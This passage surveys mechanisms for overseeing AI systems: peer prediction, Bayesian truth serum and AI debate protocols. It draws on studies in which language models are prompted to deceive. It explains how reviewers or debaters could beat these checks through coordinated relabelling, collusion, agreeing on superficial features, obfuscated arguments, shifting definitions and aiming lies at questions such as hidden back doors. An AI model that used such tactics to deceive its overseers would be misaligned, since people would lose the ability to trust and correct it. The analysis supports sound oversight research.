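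The observer can succeed if both parties care only about winning the test and choose at the same time. With two options, Babichenko's test adds the result of the decision maker's choice to the score when the parties' choices match and subtracts it when they differ. The decision maker wins if the long-run average is zero or more, and otherwise the adviser wins. Suppose one option yields 3 and the other yields 1, and only the adviser knows which is which. The adviser recommends the worse option every time. The score falls by 3 when the decision maker picks the better option, because the choices differ, and rises by 1 when the decision maker picks the worse one, because they match. A decision maker who can't tell the options apart picks each half the time, so the average is −1 and the adviser wins.

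The test identifies the better-informed party by rewarding it for bad advice, and it also encourages bad decisions. If both parties know which option is worth 3, the decision maker must avoid being predictable when the stakes are high, and in equilibrium picks the better option only one time in four. Babichenko proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable for tests that add up a fixed score for each round. With two options, no such test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the benefit of good decisions, and tossing a coin already guarantees half. More elaborate tests can confine the contest to a tiny share of the rounds and reward good results in the others.

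If one party sees the other's choice before making its own, no test of this kind identifies the better-informed party in general. That is discouraging for oversight, where a critic usually responds to an agent's proposal.

Babichenko's remedy is to ask both parties to forecast the result of the chosen option and to score the forecasts by squared error. The better-informed party then wins by reporting what it expects. An overseer could do this by asking a critic to predict the result of an agent's action as well as recommend an alternative. But this works only if someone eventually observes the consequences, which may never happen with a hidden back door.

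### Scoring reports against each other

If the outcome will never be known, the overseer can still compare reports with one another. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, devised a method called peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it helps to predict someone else's. They had product ratings and academic reviews in mind, but the numbers in their example would also fit two AI systems reviewing a program.

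Suppose half of all programs are sound and half are flawed. Two reviewers, Ruth and Sam, examine a program separately. Each gets a good impression of a sound program 85% of the time and of a flawed one 45% of the time. Ruth gets a bad impression of this one. By Bayes' rule, the program is 79% likely to be flawed, but Sam is still 54% likely to have a good impression of it. If the overseer paid Ruth for agreeing with Sam, she would do best to hide her bad impression.

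Under peer prediction, the overseer instead uses Ruth's report to estimate how likely Sam is to give each answer, then pays her the logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer Sam actually gives. The estimated chance that Sam says "good" is 71% if Ruth reports "good" and 54% if she reports "bad".

| Ruth's report | Her score if Sam says "good" | Her score if Sam says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
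| "Good" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Bad" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If Sam is honest, Ruth can expect 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69 for reporting her bad impression, and −0.75 for reporting a good one. If her impression were good, she could expect −0.60 for honesty and −0.67 for lying. Honest reporting by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by being the only one to change. Honesty scores higher because a forecaster's expected logarithmic score is highest when the probability used is the one she really holds, and an honest report makes the overseer use Ruth's. The overseer can add a constant to make the payments positive.

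The overseer needs to know the 50%, 85% and 45% to do this calculation. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past ratings. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the requirement by asking each member of a large group for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer gets a high score if it is more common than the group predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. If a large panel of reviewers like Ruth and Sam examined a flawed program, 55% would say "bad", while their average prediction (a geometric mean) would be about 37%. Saying "bad" would score ln(0.55/0.37), or about 0.4, and saying "good" would score about −0.3. Honest answers score best because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so their own answer is the one most likely to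 exceed the group's prediction. This again holds only if the others are honest and everyone starts with the same prior beliefs.

### Other ways to earn a good score

Suppose Sam says "good" about every program without looking. Ruth then earns −0.34 by always saying "good" and −0.62 by saying "bad", so she should stop looking too. Both always saying "good" is therefore also an equilibrium, and each earns −0.34 in it, compared with an average of −0.63 for honesty. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) find that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest payments in the original method, and they modify the payments so that it is. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market that scores each prediction against a later participant's. That market also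 has uninformative equilibria, but participants earn nothing in them.

A simple scoring rule can give Ruth the same average score whether she and Sam both report honestly or both reverse every report, saying "good" when their impression is bad and "bad" when it is good. Ruth gains a point if she agrees with Sam about this program and loses a point if her report matches what he said about the previous one. If both are honest, they agree about the same program 62.5% of the time and match across unrelated programs 54.5% of the time, so Ruth averages 0.08 points. If both always say "good", she gains and loses a point each time and scores zero. If both reverse every report, both kinds of match are as frequent as under honesty, so she again averages 0.08. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, prove that consistent reversal and honesty are both equilibria under this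 kind of rule.

Changing the payments seems unlikely to fix this. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), in a large class of mechanisms that don't know the participants' prior beliefs, honesty can never earn a strictly higher payment than the equilibria in which everyone relabels their answers in a coordinated way. An overseer who included a few programs whose quality she already knew could catch reviewers who reversed all their answers, but not reviewers who reversed them only for programs she couldn't check.

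Reviewers can also score higher than they would by being honest, without agreeing to deceive anyone. Suppose half of all programs have tidy comments, regardless of their quality, and both reviewers can easily see which ones do. If each says "good" exactly when the comments are tidy, their reports always match on the same program and match half the time on unrelated programs. That earns 0.5, about six times as much as honesty, and once Sam does it, Ruth's best strategy is to do the same. Two copies of one model could easily settle on the same superficial feature. Peer prediction rewards whatever the reports have in common, and the overseer has to hope that this is the quality of the program.

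Outside motives can still give someone a reason to lie about what they know. Miller and colleagues point out that an overseer can multiply all the scores by a constant large enough for honesty to outweigh a conflict of interest. In the first example, when Ruth has a bad impression, honesty is worth only about 0.06 more to her than lying. If she gained 1 from getting a flawed program approved, the overseer would have to multiply the scores by roughly fifteen, and would need some idea of what she stood to gain.

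### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests the method on language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question and are scored without an answer key. A separate model, the expert, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, once with and once without having read another participant's answer. That other participant's score is the logarithm of the probability with its answer minus the logarithm of the probability without it. If the expert gives participant A's answer a 20% chance unaided and a 40% chance after reading participant B's, B scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If B's answer lowers the estimate to 10%, B scores about −0.69. Before each estimate, the expert sees three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which give it some idea of how they respond.

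Qiu and colleagues first used the scores for training. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge's direct verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

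Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. In each test, all the participants were the same model, some prompted to answer honestly and others to write false but convincing answers. A model that judged the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceivers were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it improved as the gap widened. The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on testimony, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

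This is a promising result for overseers who are weaker than the systems they oversee, though the advantage varies widely. In one comparison, each question had one honest and one deceptive answer from the same model. The honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on which models served as expert and participant. The 81% came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion, even though the method is supposed to work better when the participants are larger than the expert. Even 81% is modest evidence if the overseer has only one question. The study used models with up to 405 billion parameters to test whether better models get higher scores, but its main deception tests stopped at 27 billion.

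The claim that the method resists deception also rests on a theorem. If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs, provided there are many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population. Both theorems concern models that pursue the score, whether because of training or their own reasoning, so they don't cover a model with a stronger competing goal. Honesty here means reporting one's own answer, which may be wrong.

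The proof measures how much information two participants' answers carry about each other, which a participant can't increase by garbling its own answer. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) bases its defence against manipulation on the same inequality. But if all participants relabel their answers one-to-one, the amount of information stays the same, so they would score as well as if they were honest. The inequality also assumes that each report depends only on the participant's own answer to the question. Reviewers who base their reports on whether the comments are tidy break that assumption, and their reports can carry more information about each other than honest reports do.

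Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, not collusion. In experiments with four participants, they varied the number of deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants generally scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. So the method doesn't simply side with the majority, at least when the expert is weak. The trends were similar in further tests with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But the experimenters prompted the deceivers to lie without giving them a way to agree on the same lie. Deceivers who coordinated would make one another's answers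 easier to predict, and would probably score better.

Other designs depend on the majority more directly. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards several models for agreeing when they judge an answer, and trains the model that wrote the answer towards the majority verdict. If most of the judges share an error, that model will learn it.

For an overseer who wants truthful answers, the most worrying numbers concern correctness. Qiu and colleagues measured how each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was right, for participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

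| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They report a correlation of 0.50 between average scores and average accuracy across subjects, and explain that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even for a good score. This explanation would account for small correlations but not negative ones, and with the largest expert, a higher peer prediction score went with a lower chance of being right. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

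An overseer therefore has to pick an expert that suits the participants and the subject. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that does best. This still requires checked outcomes, though far fewer. The chosen expert is a good guide to the unchecked questions only if the participants answer them in the same way as the test tasks.

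## Does a debate game make honesty the winning strategy?

A debate judge doesn't need the missing outcome if the debaters narrow their dispute to a small point that the judge can check, as in the vacation example. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem. Suppose the debaters are asked how many prime numbers there are up to 1,024. The correct answer is 172, but Alice says 173. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and because her two figures must add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half in two, and after ten rounds a single number is left. Alice may now be claiming that 1,023 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 1,023 by 3.

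The judge has only done some addition and tested one number. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many to count, would take just 100 rounds. If Alice had given the correct total and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no false figure to point to, and she would have won.

The judge doesn't see most of the argument. The part the judge does see is evidence about the rest only because Bob chose where to look and wanted to win. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't assess the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player. The counting game does more than rank the players, because it ends with a fact the judge can check.

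### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues explore how far this narrowing can go by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater offers evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a second debater can attack that evidence, the judge can settle still harder questions, and each further exchange extends the range. When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns and predicting the state of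 a deterministic physical system after an exponential number of steps.

The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns, with Alice going first, and Alice wins if the judge's program accepts at the end. If the answer to the problem is yes, Alice can win however Bob plays, and if it is no, Bob can win however Alice plays.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge runs an error-free program that someone has designed for the problem at hand. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. The theorem shows that a weak judge needn't limit what debate can settle, but it doesn't show that lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judges are people and the debaters are real AI systems.

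In the paper's one experiment, the honest debater had a clear advantage but didn't always win. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge. The judge was a classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, it named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular digit in advance. The debaters could consult the judge freely and searched thousands of lines of play before each move, so the honest debater's remaining losses are probably due more to the judge's weakness than to poor play.

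### A flaw that neither side can find

To know which half Alice has miscounted in the counting game, Bob has to know the correct count himself. Under the theorem, he has unlimited computing power to work it out, but real debaters don't. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions under increasingly careful rules, the dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard for anyone to locate.

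Their simplified example uses the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice claims it has none. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims each range contains no factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He has to guess, and the range he picks probably contains no factor.

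Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little, whereas the judge had no such clue in the physics arguments.

They also describe a general way for a debater, Alice, to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She supports each claim with two more in the same way, so every level doubles the number of claims while leaving exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

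A sound argument can look much the same to a judge as one with a hidden flaw. The honest side's case in a physics debate could also be long, with many steps that all had to hold. Two such cases already had around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about the simplest claims to favour the honest side. In both kinds of debate, Alice defends a complicated argument and Bob insists that it contains a flaw but can't say where. A judge who sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find the flaw will reward obfuscation, but siding with Bob whenever he insists there is one means rejecting every long argument, including sound ones.

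Bob can therefore be honest, know the correct answer and still lose. This is why the one-honest assumption also requires that the honest system can make its case. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a search would find any flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

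### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one AI, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. A second AI, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find a false step because he can go through them all. If the task takes T steps, the honest player needs only slightly more work than that (of order T log T), even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

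Guarantees of this kind have two parts, completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. Completeness means that if the claim is true, Alice will probably win by following the honest strategy, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob will probably win by following it, whatever Alice does. In the simple protocol above, the honest strategy is certain to win in both cases. In these theorems, the honest strategy usually includes giving correct answers, so a player generally has to be informed as well as honest to follow it.

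Some steps depend on human opinion. In one example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn that excludes any study with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the overseer asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings needed depends on how much a small shift in opinion could change the review's conclusion, but not on the length of the task.

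The number of ratings needed can still be very large. If shifting every rating by one percentage point would move the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer. The guarantee is also weaker than in the simple protocol. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so the overseer has to repeat the debate and accept the majority result.

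This version solves a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. Narrowing fails when the disputed process involves chance, because Alice can choose the outcome of each chance event to suit herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have each debater supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine each outcome, so neither debater controls it.

The main drawback is how much Alice has to write. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the possibility that justifying them in steps people can check would take an argument as long as the data itself. Suppose Alice reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. Writing out everything takes a million steps. If she writes only her own 1,000 steps and then expands the one Bob disputes, the total falls to 2,000, but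 this works only if Bob can tell which step to dispute. If she lies about one and he can't tell which, her argument is obfuscated and he has to expand all 1,000.

One proposed remedy is to let Bob give Alice a problem similar to the one she says she has solved, with an answer he has planted, to test whether she can solve problems of that kind. For example, if she claims that a number has no factors in a certain range, he could multiply two primes and ask her to find them. This remedy works for only some problems.

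### Putting odds on the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the other approach and rely on robust arguments. Alice, the prover, supports her answer with several subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, individually and in combination, but doesn't have to find a false one. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's figure for it is too high or too low. They then debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a claim that the judge can check. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she bet in the right direction, and loses if she didn't. In every round but the last, Bob's error is measured against the figures he gives in the next round, so he is also penalized for being inconsistent.

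Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 subclaims that must all hold, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that Alice's answer is wrong. If she bets that his 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average she gets 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Betting that 99% is too high also gives an average of zero. To gain on average, she would need to know more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

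Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The proof starts with a Bob who treats all possibilities as equally likely and corrects him wherever Alice could exploit his errors. Nobody could carry out these corrections, because calculating them requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and that he doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, though how much more depends heavily on the number of subclaims in each round. One factor in the bound is 2 to the power of three times that number, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

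Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice bets that his figure is too low and gains 0.01. She earns hardly more by telling the truth than she did by obfuscating, so the protocol can reward true arguments properly only if they are stable. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For 100 subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. The rules fix a value of ρ and multiply the stakes by it in every round, so that when Bob's figures are finally checked against the truth, an honest Alice wins back more than she has lost.

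Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol can't distinguish true but unstable arguments from false ones, so it will reject both. This rules out long mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. They suggest leaving such proofs to computer proof checkers and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The first version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the revised version of July 2026. They also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

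### Checking a random sample

In that protocol, which Li and colleagues describe in a separate paper, Alice supports her claim with subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob can either object that her conclusion would change too easily if a few of her statements were wrong, or pick one of those statements at random to debate next.

In one example, an AI agent called Alice carries out a social science research project and says that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees that it is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 600 papers and Alice says that 400 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption is not justified, at most 300 do, so she has lied about at least 100 of the 400. Her opponent, Bob, doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 400 at random, he has at least a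 1 in 4 chance of picking a lie. Ten independent picks would raise his chance of finding at least one lie to about 94%.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 of them qualify. A single false statement could overturn her majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in 50. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it. The rules therefore let him reject the argument as too sensitive, and Alice loses at once, even if everything she said was true.

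The protocol measures this with fractional block sensitivity. In these two cases, it is the number of separate groups of papers that could each overturn the conclusion. The 400 papers make four groups of 100, so the sensitivity is 4, while the 50 papers make 50 groups of one, so it is 50. The full definition allows the groups to overlap and gives them weights, so that it works for any rule that combines subclaims into a conclusion. This is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. Whenever it is at most ρ and Alice's conclusion is false, Bob can calculate how to weight a random choice among the subclaims so that he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

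Deciding whether a paper is correct may itself require a debate, in which Alice has to break that question down too. With d levels, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at every level, so he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, and the overseer would have to run the debate about 4,700 times to be 99% sure of catching a false claim. That is still far less work than checking everything, because five levels with 99 subclaims each would end in almost 10 billion claims.

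If the judge never errs, a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer, because an honest and informed Alice with a suitable argument never loses. But if the judge decided 1% of debates wrongly, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700, and a liar whom Bob caught only as often as the theorem guarantees would lose only about five more.

No other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. In the example with four groups of 100 papers, suppose Bob and the judge can look at only one paper. However they choose it, there is at least one group they have at most a 1/4 chance of looking in, and all the lies could be in that group. By the same reasoning, when there are d levels, anyone who makes m checks has an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ in telling a true claim from a false one. In the five-level example, being right 99% of the time takes at least 1,004 checks, compared with the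 protocol's 4,700. This bound holds even if an honest Bob does everything he can to help the judge, but it assumes that people's judgement is a black box that the debaters can question but can't analyse from the inside.

### How much the judge has to read

These thousands of checks seem to conflict with a more encouraging result by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that the judge has to read to decide correctly. For a question a million bits long, they put it at around 20.

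Their method also relies on Bob pointing to an error. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation that would settle the question, and Bob gives the address of a wrong step. The judge reads the address, the result Alice gave for that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with m steps, the address takes log₂ m bits and the three values take one bit each, for a total of about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

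The theorem applies this idea to the judge's own work in an ordinary debate. It shows that debate can settle exactly the same problems even when the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. (These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each question length.) A judge who reads bits at random can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits.

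The two results are consistent because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only what the judge reads after a Bob with unlimited computing power has found the error, while the lower bound for the sampling protocol also includes the work of finding it. The main obstacle for real debaters is therefore finding the flaw, since a judge can confirm one by reading very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power.

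### What an honest player can guarantee

Li and colleagues describe honesty in their protocol as a dominant strategy, one that a player can follow whatever the opponent does. This is easy to misread as a prediction that the players will be honest. What the theorem establishes is that the player with the correct answer can win by being honest, provided that a suitable argument exists. It covers only two of the four possible cases:

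| Alice's claim | Does the player with the correct answer follow the honest strategy? | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes (Alice) | Alice wins, whatever Bob does |
| True | No | Nothing |
| False | Yes (Bob) | Bob very probably wins over enough runs, whatever Alice does |
| False | No | Nothing |

If Alice makes a false claim and Bob lets it pass, the judge will name Alice the winner, even if the judge makes no mistake about anything the debaters show. The record of the debate could be identical to one in which her claim was true and Bob could find no fault with it. So the theorem shows what would follow if the one-honest assumption held for whichever player had the correct answer, but it doesn't replace that assumption.

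Irving and colleagues hope that debate can make both players honest. In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. If honesty beats every lie, a player who wants only to win has a reason to become honest, and at equilibrium both might tell the truth. This prediction depends on the players' motives and training. It fails if a player gains more from the overseer accepting a lie than from winning, or if both players agree to let a lie pass.

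The sampling protocol assumes less about Bob, who doesn't need to know whether any paper is correct. He only calculates how sensitive Alice's argument is and picks a subclaim at random. An overseer could do both with an ordinary computer program she trusts, so a false claim would face an honest Bob every time. The protocol would then be a random audit of one system, and a second system's honesty would no longer matter. The audit could still reject a true claim if Alice argued badly or had no stable argument, so the overseer would have to treat a rejected claim as unproven rather than false.

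Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee than the sampling protocol. Under its soundness theorem, for every Alice there is a Bob who stops her from profiting by lies, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. A Bob who has learned to answer one version of Alice may be unprepared when further training changes how she lies. In the sampling protocol, one strategy for Bob works against every Alice. According to Li and colleagues, training for such a dominant strategy is also much more stable in practice.

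The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also holds on average over many questions. If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly, where ε is a small number that depends on the setup. With ε = 0.001, she could be wrong on up to 500 of 100,000 questions. If 100 of those questions were about hidden back doors, she could lie about all of them without violating the theorem. The sampling protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately, so Alice can't concentrate her lies on the questions that matter most.

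Even that guarantee applies only to questions that the systems debate in front of a judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that after training, the system can answer without a debate. In the plan for doubly-efficient debate, the two systems, Alice and Bob, keep debating without human involvement, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. In both cases, trust in a new answer depends on whether the systems behave as they did when people were judging them.

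Except in the original 2018 result, the theorems define the correct answer as the one human judgement would support if people could examine every necessary step. A successful debate therefore gives the overseer the conclusion she would have reached with unlimited time. If people would misjudge some kind of evidence no matter how long they had, the "honest" strategy is to predict that misjudgement, and a debater who insisted on the truth could lose.

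### Learning to win

A winning strategy is useful only if training can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. Earlier theorems usually assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. In this paper, they know only a range of standards the judge might be using, and must learn from experience which one the judge uses. In each round, Alice proposes an answer to a new question and argues with Bob about it. Both then see the judge's verdict, but never the true answer. The paper measures success by how many rounds Alice proposes a wrong answer in.

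For some problems, competing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This is probably because a verdict shows only how the judge responds to the arguments made. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal the judge's standard, but competitors choose arguments that help them win. An overseer can't simply tell the debaters to cooperate, however, because debate's protection comes from an opponent who wants to expose errors.

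Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI systems will outdo people mainly through the kind of computing power that the PSPACE theorem describes. They think a system is more likely to have learned facts about the world that people haven't. This would make debate harder to use. Barnes and Christiano describe debate as a way of checking step-by-step reasoning, but an expert who has learned from thousands of examples may be justifiably confident in an answer without a step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow.

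Wrong verdicts make learning harder too. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, a few wrong labels each add only about one extra mistake in the long run. Debaters who see only verdicts can make many more. For any fixed number d greater than one, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but k wrong verdicts force them to make on the order of d × k mistakes. If d is 10, then 20 wrong verdicts could lead to something like 200 mistakes. These are worst cases built for a proof, so real debates may well tolerate wrong verdicts better.

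## What does cross-examination catch and what does it miss?

Debate can narrow a dispute to a small point only if a claim means the same thing when one debater attacks it as when the other made it. In Barnes and colleagues' 2020 human trials, it often didn't. The debaters argued about short but tricky physics problems, and the researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In early free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour couldn't reliably pick the right answer. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The researchers then made each debater state a few explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. But arguments were limited to 250 characters, which left little room to define unfamiliar terms, and dishonest debaters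 exploited the vagueness.

One problem concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. Suppose Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement increases. If Bob denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant only the ice. If he denies that the water would spill over, she says she meant the ice and the air. Both steps of her argument hold only if "the iceberg" changes meaning between them.

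Bob can try to explain the switch, but the judge then has to follow two meanings through two claims, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge also can't simply rule against whoever is vague, because honest debaters have the same 250-character limit and are often vague too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice taken just after she made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob has since decided to attack, so it can't pick the meaning that suits her best. This is impractical with people but easy with language models. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, an overseer can run several copies of a model or remove earlier debate messages from what the model sees.

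Suppose Alice claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three of them are no greater than 5 and two are between 5 and 10. Both counts are right if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, but then she has counted 5 twice. Bob asks a copy of Alice to define the range using "greater than" and "less than". If the copy says the range starts above 5, 7 is the only prime in it, so Bob disputes the count of two. If the copy says the range includes 5, he points out that the two ranges overlap, so the counts can't be added. If two copies give different definitions, he shows the judge both. In each case, the judge has only one small point to check.

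The copy could also refuse to answer, or say the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope that Bob could then rephrase the question, or show the judge the evasive answer if Alice tried to rely on the claim later. They accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a calculation so large that the judge can't read a full description of any stage. Alice's short summaries then fit many versions of the calculation, and Bob can't tell which half to attack. With cross-examination, he can ask separate copies of Alice about one digit at a time. The copies can't adjust their answers to one another, so their most common answers amount to a complete record of the calculation, though nobody writes it out. Bob can search this record for a false step and expose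 Alice if she later departs from it. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

Real debaters may still be unable to find the false step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano had already added cross-examination to their rules when they ran into arguments whose flaws neither side could locate. A debater can give consistent answers about such an argument.

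Cross-examination can also harm an honest debater who makes occasional mistakes. The rules allowed Bob to put the same question to about ten copies of Alice and show the judge whichever answer he liked. If each copy of an honest Alice has a 5% chance of misreading the question, the chance that at least one of ten misreads it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A judge who treated every contradiction as a lie would often punish her unfairly. Showing the judge all ten answers would be safer.

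Barnes and colleagues also worry about training. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates must choose the same move without any secret way to coordinate. They think this game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle down.

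### When the steps are matters of opinion

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use copies for a different purpose in their protocol for uncertain judgments. In their caffeine example, Alice claims that the researcher's plan would give the answer "yes" with probability at least two-thirds. The debate then goes as follows.

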